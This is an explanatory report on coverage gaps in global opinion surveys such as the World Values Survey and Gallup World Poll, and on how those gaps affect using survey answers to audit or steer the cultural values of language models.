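# Coverage gaps in global value surveys and who goes unrepresented in alignment targets

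## How opinion surveys came to be used as a measure of AI values

Social scientists designed cross-national opinion surveys to compare populations by asking samples of people in many countries the same questions, on subjects such as religion, family, politics and trust. Since about 2023, AI researchers have also put these questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and compared the models' answers with the human ones. Some researchers also adjust a model until its answers come closer to those of a chosen country. Both uses treat the respondents as representative of people who weren't surveyed, so it matters who the respondents were.

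The surveys are much older than their use as a measure of AI values. *The Globalization of Surveys* (Smith and Fu, 2014) traces cross-national polling to the late 1930s, when the American and British branches of Gallup began to ask parallel questions. For the next three decades, most such studies were one-off projects by small groups of researchers, heavily focused on Europe. Standing programmes began in the 1970s with the European Community's Eurobarometer. The European and World Values Surveys followed in 1981 and the International Social Survey Programme in 1985.

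### One question, from Lebanon to a model

In 2018, interviewers for the World Values Survey asked 1,200 people in Lebanon how much they trusted people of another nationality. Using their answers to score a language model takes several steps, and people can be left out at most of them.

Survey organisers first choose a target population, the people the survey is meant to describe. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with fieldwork from 2017 to 2022, the target population was people aged 18 or over who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language.

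The fieldwork team needs a sampling frame, the list or map from which it picks people. New Zealand's team used the electoral roll, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand*. Lebanon's team used a database of households pinned to aerial images, which covered 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households, according to the association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon*. The other 67,000, or 7.6%, were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and the former "security belt" in the south.

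The team drew about 120 clusters of households from the frame, with larger clusters more likely to be chosen, then ten households from each cluster and one adult from each household. When selection is random at every stage, the result is a probability sample, in which every person in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. In quota sampling, interviewers fill set numbers of, say, women or young people with whoever is willing, so nobody can calculate a given person's chance of selection. The organisers permitted both methods in the 2005–2009 wave, according to *World Values Survey 2005-2009* from the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), which catalogues survey data.

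The Lebanese sample was narrower than the survey's target population, which was residents aged 18 and over. The Association's document describes a sample of Lebanese citizens, so a question about trust in people of other nationalities went only to Lebanese nationals. Interviewers also chose only among adults over 21 who were available at the time of the visit. Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys*, treat a restriction to people who happen to be at home as a lowering of standards.

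In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), 3% of respondents trusted people of another nationality completely, 34.5% somewhat, 32.1% not very much and 29.8% not at all, while seven people (0.6%) did not know. A set of shares like this is an opinion distribution. IHSN warns that the figures count cases in a file and do not describe the population.

Survey researchers use weighting to count some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known population shares. Some weights follow from the survey's design. If interviewers select one adult per household, a person living alone is four times as likely to be chosen as a person living with three other adults, so the second person's answer should count four times as much. Other weights can adjust for groups that the sampling frame or the interviews underrepresent. But weighting can only adjust the answers a survey has collected. If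 a survey misses the southern suburbs of Beirut, and people there think differently from people of the same age and sex elsewhere, giving the others more weight does not capture the suburbs' views.

The last step brings in the model. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, set a pattern at the AI company Anthropic that many later researchers have followed. For each question *q* they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer option, *P*ₘ. For each country they divided the number of respondents who chose an option by the number who answered, which gives *P*꜀. The score of model *m* against country *c* is the average similarity over all *n* questions:

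$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \mathrm{Sim}\big(P_m(q),\,P_c(q)\big)$$

Their similarity measure was one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ. It ignores the order of the answer options. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used the Wasserstein distance instead, which treats a shift from "completely" to "somewhat" as smaller than a shift from "completely" to "not at all".

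The Lebanese question shows how the second measure works. Suppose a model gives 10%, 60%, 25% and 5% to the four options, from most trust to least. The measure leaves out "don't know" answers and compares running totals of the model's and the sample's shares, starting with the most trusting option. The totals differ by 7, 32 and 25 percentage points. These differences add up to 0.64, and dividing by the three steps between the first option and the last gives a distance of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

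The country formula in Durmus and colleagues' paper counts each respondent once, without weights. Researchers sometimes leave weights out on purpose. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which tested models against the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel, dropped the population weights so that large countries would not dominate the results.

### Gaps, refusals and misread questions

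A coverage gap consists of people, places or countries that had no chance of selection, such as the 67,000 unlisted Lebanese households. An exclusion is a place or group that the organisers deliberately leave out and record as omitted. South Korea's team omitted Jeju Island because it holds less than 1% of the population, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. Argentina's team omitted people in prisons, hospitals and other institutions, according to the association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Argentina*. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* states that teams in the eighth wave must cover at least 95% of a country's population and may drop regions with less than 1–3% of it. Lebanon's list covered 92.4% of households, so it would probably have fallen short of the 95% minimum.

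Nonresponse is a failure to get an interview, or an answer, from someone the team selected. The World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021)* (2021) gives no nonresponse figure for the Lebanese study. As a guide, Arab Barometer's *Country Report* (2019), which covers a different survey in the same country and year, gives a cooperation rate of 64% for its 2,400 interviews, so roughly a third of the people contacted did not take part. Fieldworkers can try to reduce nonresponse by going back or writing again (New Zealand's team planned up to four mailings), and they can at least count the refusals, but they have no such count of people missing from the sampling frame.

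Better sampling would not fix a misunderstood question, because the survey already reached the right person and got an answer. Lyberg and colleagues give the example of "hard work", which Americans readily take as a means of getting ahead in life. Respondents in some other countries have taken it to mean work that is difficult to do, perhaps because difficult jobs pay more.

In the Lebanese sample, 29.8% of respondents did not trust people of another nationality at all. The national figure would be about 35% if everyone in the unlisted households felt the same way, and about 27.5% if none of them did. These estimates assume that households are of equal size and that there are no other errors. The true figure is presumably between the two, but the survey alone cannot show where.

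### The main surveys

The table covers the surveys that matter most for work on AI. Practice varies by country and survey round, so the entries describe what is typical.

| Survey | Who runs it | Minimum age | Interview mode | Sample per country | Use by AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | National academic teams under the World Values Survey Association | 18 (16 or 17 where people vote at that age) | Face to face | 1,200; 1,000 in small countries, 1,500 in very large ones | Very common |
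| European Values Study | National academic teams in Europe | 18 | Face to face | 1,200; 1,000 in small countries | Common, usually merged with the World Values Survey |
| Pew Global Attitudes | Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation | 18 | Face to face or telephone; online in a few countries | About 1,000 | Common |
| Gallup World Poll | Gallup, a commercial polling company | 15 | Face to face or telephone | About 1,000 | Seldom |
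| Regional barometers (Afrobarometer, Arab Barometer, Latinobarómetro and others) | Separate research networks | Usually 18 | Face to face | 1,200 to 2,400 | Occasional |
| International Social Survey Programme | National survey institutes, each paying its own costs | Usually 18 | Face to face or self-completed | 1,000 to 1,400 | Occasional |

The sample sizes required for the two values surveys are effective sizes, so a team has to interview more people if clustering and weighting reduce precision, a loss known as the design effect. The European Values Study's *Methodology EVS 2017* sets the same thresholds and the same kind of target population as the World Values Survey, which makes the two surveys easy to combine. Their joint file for 2017–2022 contains 156,658 interviews, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*.

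Surveys with similar entries in the table can cover different populations. As a general rule, the World Values Survey includes residents of any nationality, whereas the Arab Barometer's Lebanese survey covered citizens aged 18 and above (Alayli, 2022, *Public Opinion in Lebanon*). Surveys also differ in how much effort interviewers make to reach respondents. Gallup's interviewers try a household up to three times, unless someone refuses outright.

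### Why AI researchers chose them

Durmus and colleagues gave three reasons for using Pew and World Values Survey questions, which they gathered into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Social scientists had already done rigorous work on the questions. People across the world had answered them, so the researchers could compare human and machine answers. Multiple-choice answers are also easy to score, whereas open-ended replies require judgement.

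It also helped that anyone can download the World Values Survey's data for free, though the licence for the seventh wave rules out commercial use. That restriction should matter little to an academic auditor, but it could matter a good deal to a company that wants to train a product on the answers.

Researchers now also choose the World Values Survey partly out of habit. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) recommends it for its scope and for not treating human preferences as the same everywhere, and cites several earlier AI papers that used it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes the survey as globally validated and widely adopted. Both papers rely on the seventh wave. The eighth began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, so researchers are testing 2026 models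 against answers people gave between 2017 and 2022.

Researchers who use opinion surveys to measure AI values know that the surveys have limits. Durmus and colleagues accepted that their work shares the limitations of survey research, and that nobody designed these questions for language models. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), a study of whether closer cultural alignment makes models less diverse, acknowledges concerns about how representative the samples are and attributes them to the field as a whole. That is fair, but it also gives each new research team a reason to leave the problem to someone else.

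### Auditing and steering

Researchers use the survey answers to audit models or to steer them. In a value audit, they compare a model's answers with those of human populations without changing the model. In steering, they use prompting or training to change the model's answers to match those of a chosen population. The alignment target is the set of values, answers or preferences used as the standard in either case.

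As part of their audit, Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it in the survey data. The Russian figure fits *Russia's Weakened Democratic Embrace*, a report by the pollster, Pew Research Center, which found that Russians preferred a strong economy by almost six to one.

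The same researchers tried steering the model with a prompt that asked how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults. The share for "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, far above the roughly 31% of Russian respondents who had given that answer.

A gap in the survey harms the two uses differently. In an audit, a missing country or answer leaves a visible blank. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) could map the cultural values of only 88 countries, compared with 107 in an earlier study, mainly because several European countries lacked data on some of the ten required questions. A gap within a surveyed country is harder to notice, because the score looks as complete as any other. Suppose that including the unlisted Lebanese households would raise the share with no trust in other nationalities from the sample's 30% to 35%. A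 model that gave exactly 35% would then lose marks for disagreeing with the sample.

Steering a model by training it on survey answers copies the survey's gaps into the model. Developers who trained the same model on the Lebanese sample would move it from the right figure to the wrong one, and its users would get the wrong figure. When researchers instead steer by naming a country in a prompt, the model draws on what it learned from its training text, and the survey gap distorts only the check on whether the steering worked. A country with no survey provides neither answers for training nor a way to check the steering. Its people get the model's default, which Durmus and colleagues found closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America.

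Surveys can also miss side effects on people they leave out. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models with 63 demographic groups in the United States, Poland and China, defined by country, sex, age and education. They then trained each model further on the five groups it matched worst. For Bielik, a Polish model, misalignment fell by 16.8% and all five groups gained, but the groups it matched worst were now elderly Chinese instead of elderly Americans. The researchers could detect this shift because the survey included both groups. If the shift had been to people who could not have been selected for the survey, the same test would have shown only the improvement.

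## Participation records: which countries and questions are missing

The largest coverage gaps in the World Values Survey are whole countries. Data archives publish lists of the countries in each wave, so anyone can count the missing ones. The lists seldom include reasons why a country is missing, but readers can infer some of them from funding records and the survey's appeals for help.

### Seven waves of the World Values Survey

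The first wave of the World Values Survey consisted of 13,586 interviews in Argentina, Australia, Finland, Hungary, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 1981-1984, Wave 1* (2021). The European Values Study covered 16 countries in the same years. The World Values Survey later expanded well beyond its first ten countries, but its coverage of sub-Saharan Africa has shrunk since 2009.

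| Wave | Fieldwork | Countries and territories | Interviews | Sub-Saharan African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1981–1984 | 10 | 13,586 | South Africa |
| 2 to 4 | 1990–2004 | About 112 national surveys over three waves | About 160,000 | Several, including Tanzania and Uganda |
| 5 | 2005–2009 | 58 | 83,975 | Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mali, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia |
| 6 | 2010–2014 | 60 | 89,565 | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Zimbabwe |
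| 7 | 2017–2022 | 66 | 97,220 | Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe |

The interview counts for waves 5 and 6 come from IHSN's *World Values Survey 2005-2009, Wave 5* (2021) and *World Values Survey 2010-2014, Wave 6* (2021), and those for wave 7 come from GESIS. The row for waves 2 to 4 is the result of subtracting the other rows from the 306 national surveys and 442,473 interviews listed in World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024). The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, counts 24,553, 77,761 and 60,012 interviews in those three waves. It counts 62,927 for wave 7, about a third fewer than GESIS does.

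The World Values Survey describes itself as covering almost 120 societies and nearly 95% of the world's population. These figures are totals over four decades, and no single wave comes close to them. The survey's own series contains 108 countries and territories, and reaches 120 only when the European Values Study is added. The total includes Tanzania, Uganda and Saudi Arabia, which last took part in 2004 or earlier.

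### Who was absent from wave 7

The table groups the 66 countries and territories of wave 7, the wave that recent AI papers use, by region. It also lists the most populous countries missing from that wave.

| Region | In wave 7 | Largest absent countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe | DR Congo, Tanzania, South Africa, Uganda, Angola |
| Middle East and North Africa | Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia, Turkey | Sudan, Algeria, Saudi Arabia, Yemen |
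| South Asia | Bangladesh, India, Maldives, Pakistan | Afghanistan, Nepal, Sri Lanka |
| East and South-East Asia | China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Macau, Malaysia, Mongolia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam | North Korea, Cambodia |
| Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Turkmenistan |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Peru, Puerto Rico, Uruguay, Venezuela | Haiti, Cuba, Dominican Republic |
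| North America and Oceania | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United States | Papua New Guinea |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Germany, Netherlands, Great Britain, Northern Ireland, Andorra, Greece, Cyprus, Czechia, Slovakia, Romania, Serbia, Ukraine, Russia, Armenia | France, Italy, Spain and Poland, all in the European Values Study |

Outside Europe, the largest absent country was the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with about 100 million people. Also absent were Tanzania (about 65 million), South Africa (about 60 million), and Sudan, Uganda and Algeria (roughly 45 million each). According to the World Values Survey's country list, DR Congo, Sudan, Afghanistan and Angola do not appear in any of the seven waves.

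Four sub-Saharan countries took part in wave 7: Nigeria (about 220 million people in 2022), Ethiopia (125 million), Kenya (55 million) and Zimbabwe (16 million). Together they had about 415 million of the region's roughly 1.2 billion people, or about 35%. Worldwide, about 80% of people (6.4 billion of 8 billion) lived in a participating country. Both percentages overstate coverage because they count everyone in a participating country as covered.

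The global share also depends heavily on India. Fieldwork there took place in June and July 2023, after the wave's official end. The European Values Study reports that the Indian data entered the file in April 2024, together with Uzbekistan's. An earlier release without either country covered about 62% of the world's population. Durmus and colleagues published their study of global opinion in 2023, so they could not have drawn Indian answers from this wave. Two papers that cite "wave 7" may therefore differ by 1.4 billion people in the population they cover, depending on which release they used.

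Under a cooperation agreement, the European Values Study (2023) has primary responsibility for Europe and the World Values Survey for everywhere else. Merging their files adds 26 countries and raises coverage to about 84% of the world's population, but Belgium, Ireland, Moldova and Kosovo are still missing. The European Values Study has also shrunk, from 47 countries or regions in its 2008 wave to 36 in its 2017 wave.

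### Pew and Afrobarometer

By the Collective Intelligence Project's count, Pew interviewed 41,483 people in 35 countries between January and May 2024. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey covered about twice as many countries but took six and a half years. It started in Bolivia in January 2017 and ended in India, and the COVID-19 pandemic fell in between. Differences between two countries in the wave 7 data can therefore partly reflect when each was surveyed.

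Afrobarometer's ninth round, from 2021 to 2023, included 53,444 interviews in 39 African countries. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey covered only eight, including those in North Africa. Survey teams were evidently able to work in most of the continent at the time, so a general inability to conduct interviews there does not explain the gap. But an AI researcher can't simply add the Afrobarometer data to the World Values Survey, because the two surveys ask different questions.

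### Where absence is common

Studies of survey participation find that the same countries tend to be missing. *Europe of Uneven Data* (2018) examined 89 waves of 21 survey projects that asked about corruption in 45 European countries between 1989 and 2017. Some countries appeared systematically more often than others, the differences grew over time, and post-Soviet countries were particularly underrepresented. *Representation of Southeast European Countries in International Survey Projects* (2014) found that general-population surveys between 1990 and 2010 repeatedly left out some countries in the region. According to the paper, this could bias comparisons because atypical cases were among those missing.

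The two values surveys cover these places better. Their joint file for 2017–2022 includes 13 of the 15 former Soviet states (all but Moldova and Turkmenistan) and nearly all of south-eastern Europe.

Pooling many surveys reduces the gaps but does not close them. Kolczynska reports in *Exploring the dataset of survey datasets* that the Survey Data Recycling project combined 22 international survey projects that ran between 1966 and 2013, with 2,289,060 respondents in 142 countries and territories. The world has about 195 states, so more than 50 of them are missing from the combined data.

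Region is the clearest predictor of absence from wave 7. Nine of South America's twelve states took part, compared with four of the nearly 50 in sub-Saharan Africa. Income is a weaker guide, since Ethiopia, Tajikistan and Bangladesh took part but none of the six Gulf monarchies did. Some authoritarian states (China, Iran and Vietnam) and some small ones (Andorra and the Maldives) also took part, so neither trait rules a country out. These are simple comparisons from a list, and a proper test would have to separate traits that often go together, such as poverty, conflict and a shortage of universities.

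### The eighth wave so far

Canada and Thailand were the first countries surveyed in the eighth wave of the World Values Survey. In January 2025, the organisers named 17 more countries where fieldwork was under way or due to start soon (World Values Survey, 2025). Three of these, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, are in sub-Saharan Africa. The organisers aim to cover more than 80 countries and to expand coverage in developing regions.

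Countries have progressed unevenly through wave 8 of the World Values Survey. A team has carried out the Indonesian interviews, according to Universitas Sebelas Maret's *World Values Survey Indonesia Wave 8*, while British and Dutch researchers scheduled theirs for 2026. The European Values Study's new round started in its first country in December 2025, and other countries were to follow during 2026, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. The World Values Survey may miss its 2026 deadline. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022), the final report on the South African survey, gives the end of 2028 as the expected date for the whole wave. AI researchers will probably depend on wave 7 for some time.

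### Why countries are absent

The World Values Survey relies on a principal investigator for each country, who raises the money and oversees the fieldwork. In January 2025 it appealed for investigators, particularly for countries in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. It offered them early access to the data and the chance to add up to 40 of their own questions, and it accepted people who lived outside the country they would survey. Two of these four regions also have the widest gaps in wave 7, which suggests that a lack of willing researchers is a major cause.

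Conducting the interviews takes considerable work. In Indonesia, psychology lecturers recruited their students as interviewers and sent them to Java, Sumatra, Kalimantan, Sulawesi and smaller islands. One student described having to meet demanding daily quotas and being mistaken for a salesperson.

In the same appeal, the organisers listed Chile, Germany, Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Mongolia, Peru and Singapore among the places where teams were still looking for funds. Some of these are rich, so national wealth does not guarantee a survey. Having a domestic funder to ask does help. The British team has a £1 million grant from the country's Economic and Social Research Council, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. The Institute for Social Research's *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey* records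 that American researchers also had to submit a proposal for support.

South Africa was the only African country in the first wave of the World Values Survey. It took part in the fifth and sixth waves but not the seventh. According to Stellenbosch University's *The World Values Survey, South Africa*, the country and its region attracted much foreign interest and research funding in the 1990s but have received less attention over the past twenty years.

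A Swedish research foundation funded its return, awarding 2,882,000 kronor in 2022 to the University of Gothenburg, which worked with an investigator at Stellenbosch. The polling company Ipsos then interviewed 4,000 people face to face in seven languages between October and December 2024. Alexander explains that the team needed roughly three times the usual sample because it wanted a margin of error below two percentage points in a very diverse country.

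The grant works out at about 720 kronor (£55) per interview. At that rate, a standard sample of 1,200 would cost around 865,000 kronor, and forty such surveys would cost about 35 million kronor, or less than £3 million. These figures are rough, because translation and planning costs do not fall in proportion to the sample, and interviewing in DR Congo could well cost more than in South Africa. Still, the total is small enough that finding forty capable teams might be harder than paying them.

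Governments in some countries must approve opinion polls, and can refuse permission or object to particular questions. This may partly explain the absence of the Gulf monarchies, where money is not scarce, but it is only a guess, because Kuwait and Qatar both took part in wave 6 and the participation lists do not record refusals.

Yemen took part in wave 6 but not wave 7, which fits the outbreak of its civil war between the two. Conflict does not always prevent a survey, since teams interviewed people in Iraq in 2018 and in Libya in the winter of 2021–2022. Ethiopian fieldwork ended in March 2020, eight months before war began in Tigray, and interviewers in Myanmar finished less than a year before the 2021 coup. Researchers can still use the answers from these two countries, but they predate the upheaval.

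**Late or withdrawn data.** A country may be surveyed but missing from the file that researchers download. The organisers admit a country only once its team has delivered full documentation. IHSN lists Bahrain among the countries new to the November 2014 release of wave 6, but not among the 60 countries in its current description of the wave. Haiti's 2016 survey was added to the same wave in 2018. India's wave 6 data also arrived late, and two regions were missing from the sample.

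In 2025, cuts to American foreign aid ended US funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which measure health, fertility and household conditions in poorer countries. These surveys do not measure values broadly, so they could not replace the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey raises its fieldwork money country by country, so a loss of aid would affect it through individual teams and the local companies that interview for them.

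### Questions that some countries did not ask

A country can take part in a survey without asking every question. In the World Values Survey, a national team may leave out up to 12 questions, and the executive committee must approve any change to the questionnaire, according to IHSN. The main questionnaire for wave 8 has more than 200 questions, so the limit is at most about 6% of them. The limit covers only the number of questions, so a team could stay within it and still drop everything about, say, sexual morality or confidence in the police.

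The omissions are unlikely to be random, because teams sometimes drop questions that have proved problematic in their country. A question about homosexuality or trust in the government is more likely to cause trouble than one about the importance of leisure. The missing answers may therefore cluster in the subjects on which countries differ most and on which AI researchers most want to test a model.

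Some gaps arise when survey files are combined. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey has 613 variables and the European Values Study's 2017 wave has 474, but GESIS could include only 231 in the joint file, including technical ones. An AI researcher who wants French and Italian respondents must therefore give up many of the World Values Survey's questions. Even the shared questions lack some data, as with the missing European data in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*.

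Other surveys have similar gaps. Kolczynska calculated the share of national surveys in each project that included a given question, using data up to 2013. In Afrobarometer, 82% had a usable question on trust in parliament, but only 42% had one on trust in other people. In the Arab Barometer, every national survey had a question on trust in other people, but only 81% had one on trust in parliament. The figures do not show whether a question is missing because a team avoided it as too sensitive or because the organisers had not yet added it to the questionnaire.

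Surveys on the same subject may ask about different periods. Some ask whether a person has taken part in a demonstration in the past year, others use periods of up to ten years, and others ask whether the person has ever done so. More people will say yes to the last version.

These small differences can exclude countries that did take part in a survey when researchers require a complete set of questions. Kolczynska looked for national surveys that recorded age, gender, education, rural residence, trust in parliament and whether people had ever demonstrated. Of the 22 projects, only seven had any surveys that qualified, and Afrobarometer was not among them. The number of countries and territories fell from 142 to 111, and the number of respondents fell by 69%.

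Background questions can also be missing. In Pew's 2024 survey, only the 20 countries with face-to-face interviews have data on whether respondents live in a town or the countryside. The Collective Intelligence Project could not classify respondents in the other 15 as urban or rural, so nobody can use that survey to check whether a model matches rural opinion there.

Questions that respondents refuse to answer are a separate problem from questions they are never asked. One of the Indonesian interviewers reported frequent refusals on political subjects, but refusals are normally coded in the data file. When a team doesn't ask a question, the data can't show how many people would have refused to answer it.

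### Whether absent countries would change the results

An absent country distorts a result only if its people would have answered differently. Suppose that a share *w* of a population lives in countries that did not take part. If the average answer is *y*꜀ in the participating countries and *y*ₐ in the absent ones, the error in the overall average is

$$y_c - y = w\,(y_c - y_a)$$

In wave 7, the share of people living in absent countries, *w*, is about 0.20 for the world and 0.65 for sub-Saharan Africa. If 50% of people in the participating countries agree with a statement and 40% in the absent ones do, the survey overstates global agreement by two percentage points. The same difference within sub-Saharan Africa would overstate agreement there by 6.5 points.

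Participation lists provide *w*, but they don't show whether the absent populations hold different values. For some countries, researchers can look for clues in other data. People in South Africa, Ghana and Rwanda answered many of the same questions in earlier waves, and Afrobarometer covers some of the same subjects in many more countries. Researchers will also be able to use South Africa's new data to check directly how well Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe represented at least one of the absent African countries. But the World Values Survey has no earlier answers from DR Congo, which has a larger population than Germany.

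## Fieldwork records: places and languages left out within surveyed countries

A country can take part in a survey while millions of its people have no chance of being interviewed. Fieldwork teams skip districts that are dangerous, remote or expensive to reach, and they offer the questionnaire in only some of the country's languages.

Gallup keeps the most systematic record of excluded areas and interview languages, though AI researchers seldom use its World Poll. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* lists both for national samples from 2005 to 2024, in the same columns for every country. *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), from the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, has the same information for 2025. The foundation adds its own questions to Gallup's survey, so both polls use the same samples.

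### The claim to represent 98% of adults

According to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026), the World Poll covers over 150 countries and areas, and its samples represent more than 98% of all adults, defined as people aged 15 and over. On its web page *World Poll Methodology*, Gallup instead describes the countries as "home to" 98% of adults. That wording is more accurate, because the percentage only makes sense if it counts every adult in a participating country, including those in areas the interviewers never visited. *Comprehensive Global Research That Drives Strategic Leadership*, a Gallup page for prospective clients, gives lower figures of more than 140 countries and over 95% of adults.

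The lower figure fits 2025 better. Gallup surveyed 140 countries and territories that year, but not Iran, Sudan, Afghanistan, Yemen or Angola, which together have about 260 million people. All the countries it left out have roughly 5% of the world's population, so about 95% of people lived in a country it surveyed.

Multiplying each excluded share in the 2025 table by the country's population gives about 165 million people in excluded areas outside India. For India, the table gives the excluded share only as less than 10%. The areas excluded there are the north-eastern states, Jammu and Kashmir, and remote islands, which had about 5% of India's people at the 2011 census, equivalent to some 70 million today. Subtracting the total of around 235 million people, nearly 3% of the world, lowers coverage to about 92%. These figures are rough, and the 92% still includes homeless people, nomads and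 residents of institutions, whom Gallup does not interview.

Gallup also describes its samples as randomly selected, with some exceptions, of which China is by far the largest. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, the Chinese respondents in 2023 and 2025 came from commercial web panels that people choose to join. Gallup set quotas for age, gender, region and education, then weighted the answers to resemble the population. But nobody outside the panels could be selected, and the chance of selection for panel members cannot be calculated. Without China, which has about 17% of the world's population, random samples covered roughly 75% of the world in 2025.

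For a global average, the difference between 98% and 92% coverage hardly matters. If the missing 8% differed from everyone else by ten percentage points on some question, the average would be wrong by 0.8 points. Leaving out the same people affects their own countries' averages far more.

### Why interviewers leave places out

The table sorts Gallup's main exclusions by cause. The figures are for 2024, except those for Somalia, Mozambique and Cameroon (2025) and Tajikistan (2023).

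| Cause | Share of the country's population excluded |
|---|---|
| Insecurity | Ethiopia 30%, Somalia 29%, DR Congo 19%, Burkina Faso 18%, Mozambique 11%, Nigeria 7% |
| Disputed territory, or territory outside the government's control | Moldova 13%, Ukraine 12%, Lebanon 10%, Georgia 8% |
| Very small settlements | Senegal 18%, Côte d'Ivoire 9%, Togo 7%, Ghana 4%, Botswana 4% |
| Remoteness | Argentina 4%, Albania 2%, Egypt under 2%, Canada 0.3% |
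| Disaster | Türkiye 4% |
| Official closure | Tajikistan 3% |
| A mixture of insecurity, access and settlement size | Chad 23%, Mali 23%, Cameroon 21%, Madagascar 17% |

Gallup gives a single exclusion percentage per country, which doesn't show how much each cause contributes when there are several. Senegal's figure, for example, includes one unsafe commune in the south, but most of it must come from villages and neighbourhoods with fewer than 50 households.

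The exclusion of very small settlements is the easiest of these gaps to close. Interviewers can reach a village of 40 households, unlike some war zones, although a team may travel for hours to complete eight or ten interviews. Survey designers can combine small villages into larger units before drawing the sample, so that everyone has a chance of being selected. Leaving the villages out saves money but excludes the most rural people in the country, and weighting by age, gender and education would not necessarily correct for their absence.

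Government restrictions appear only occasionally in the fieldwork records. By 2023, Tajikistan's national security service had closed the mountainous region of Gorno-Badakhshan to all surveys and field research. In Lebanon in 2024, Gallup did not survey areas under Hezbollah's strict control, including neighbourhoods in Beirut's southern suburbs. The World Values Survey's 2018 household list also had a gap in those suburbs. Both surveys therefore missed parts of the same area, so combining their data would not necessarily fill the gap.

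The share of people excluded from Gallup's Palestinian sample depends on how the territory is defined. Gallup did not interview anyone in the Gaza Strip in 2024 or 2025. It calls the sample "West Bank and East Jerusalem" and puts the excluded areas at about 2% of that population. About 2.1 million of the 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza lived in Gaza, so the sample left out around 40% of the combined population.

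Some of the percentages look unreliable. In Türkiye, Gallup excluded the provinces of Gaziantep and Şanlıurfa and parts of three others after the earthquake of February 2023. The list of places is identical in 2023 and 2024, but the excluded share falls from 12% to 4%. Gaziantep and Şanlıurfa alone have about 5% of Türkiye's population, so 4% is too low.

The shares for Ethiopia, Chad, Mali, DR Congo, Burkina Faso and Madagascar were identical in 2024 and 2025. In DR Congo, rebels captured Goma and Bukavu between the two surveys. Gallup may already have excluded the affected areas, or it may have reused the 2024 figure.

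### Forty million people in Ethiopia

In 2024, Gallup excluded the whole Amhara region of Ethiopia because of a state of emergency, along with the Harari region and the urban parts of the Somali and Tigray regions. These areas held 30% of Ethiopia's roughly 132 million people, or about 40 million. That is more than sixty times the population of Montenegro, which had about 620,000 people and 1,000 interviews.

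Global and regional averages still include people in the excluded areas. When Lloyd's Register Foundation combines countries, it scales up each national sample to the country's full population aged 15 and over. Ethiopia has about 80 million people of that age, so each of the 1,000 respondents in 2025 represented about 80,000 people on average. If the excluded areas have the same age structure as the rest of the country, only about 56 million of the 80 million lived where an interview was possible. The answers of Ethiopians living elsewhere stood in for the other 24 million.

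That substitution may do little harm on some questions, but it is much riskier on trust in the army or the government, because Amhara was excluded due to a conflict. If people in the excluded areas differed from other Ethiopians by 20 percentage points, the national figure would be off by six points. Gallup's margin of error for the 2024 sample was four points, which covers only chance variation in the sample, not the effect of missing regions.

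### How exclusions have changed since 2005

Exclusions change with wars and peace settlements. In Mali, Gallup left out about 5% of the population in 2006 and 23% in 2024. It listed no exclusions in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mozambique or Nigeria in its first round, but now has substantial ones in all four. Coverage improved in Sri Lanka, where Gallup excluded about 10% of the population during the civil war and none in 2024. The excluded share also fell in Uganda, from 10% to 2% or less, and in Madagascar, from 35% to 17%.

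When the areas left out of a country's survey change, its trend line partly compares different places. Gallup's 2006 survey of Mali already left out the north because of war, and by 2024 Gallup also left out Mopti, a populous region in the centre. If trust in the government appeared to rise between the two surveys, one reason could be that interviewers no longer visited Mopti.

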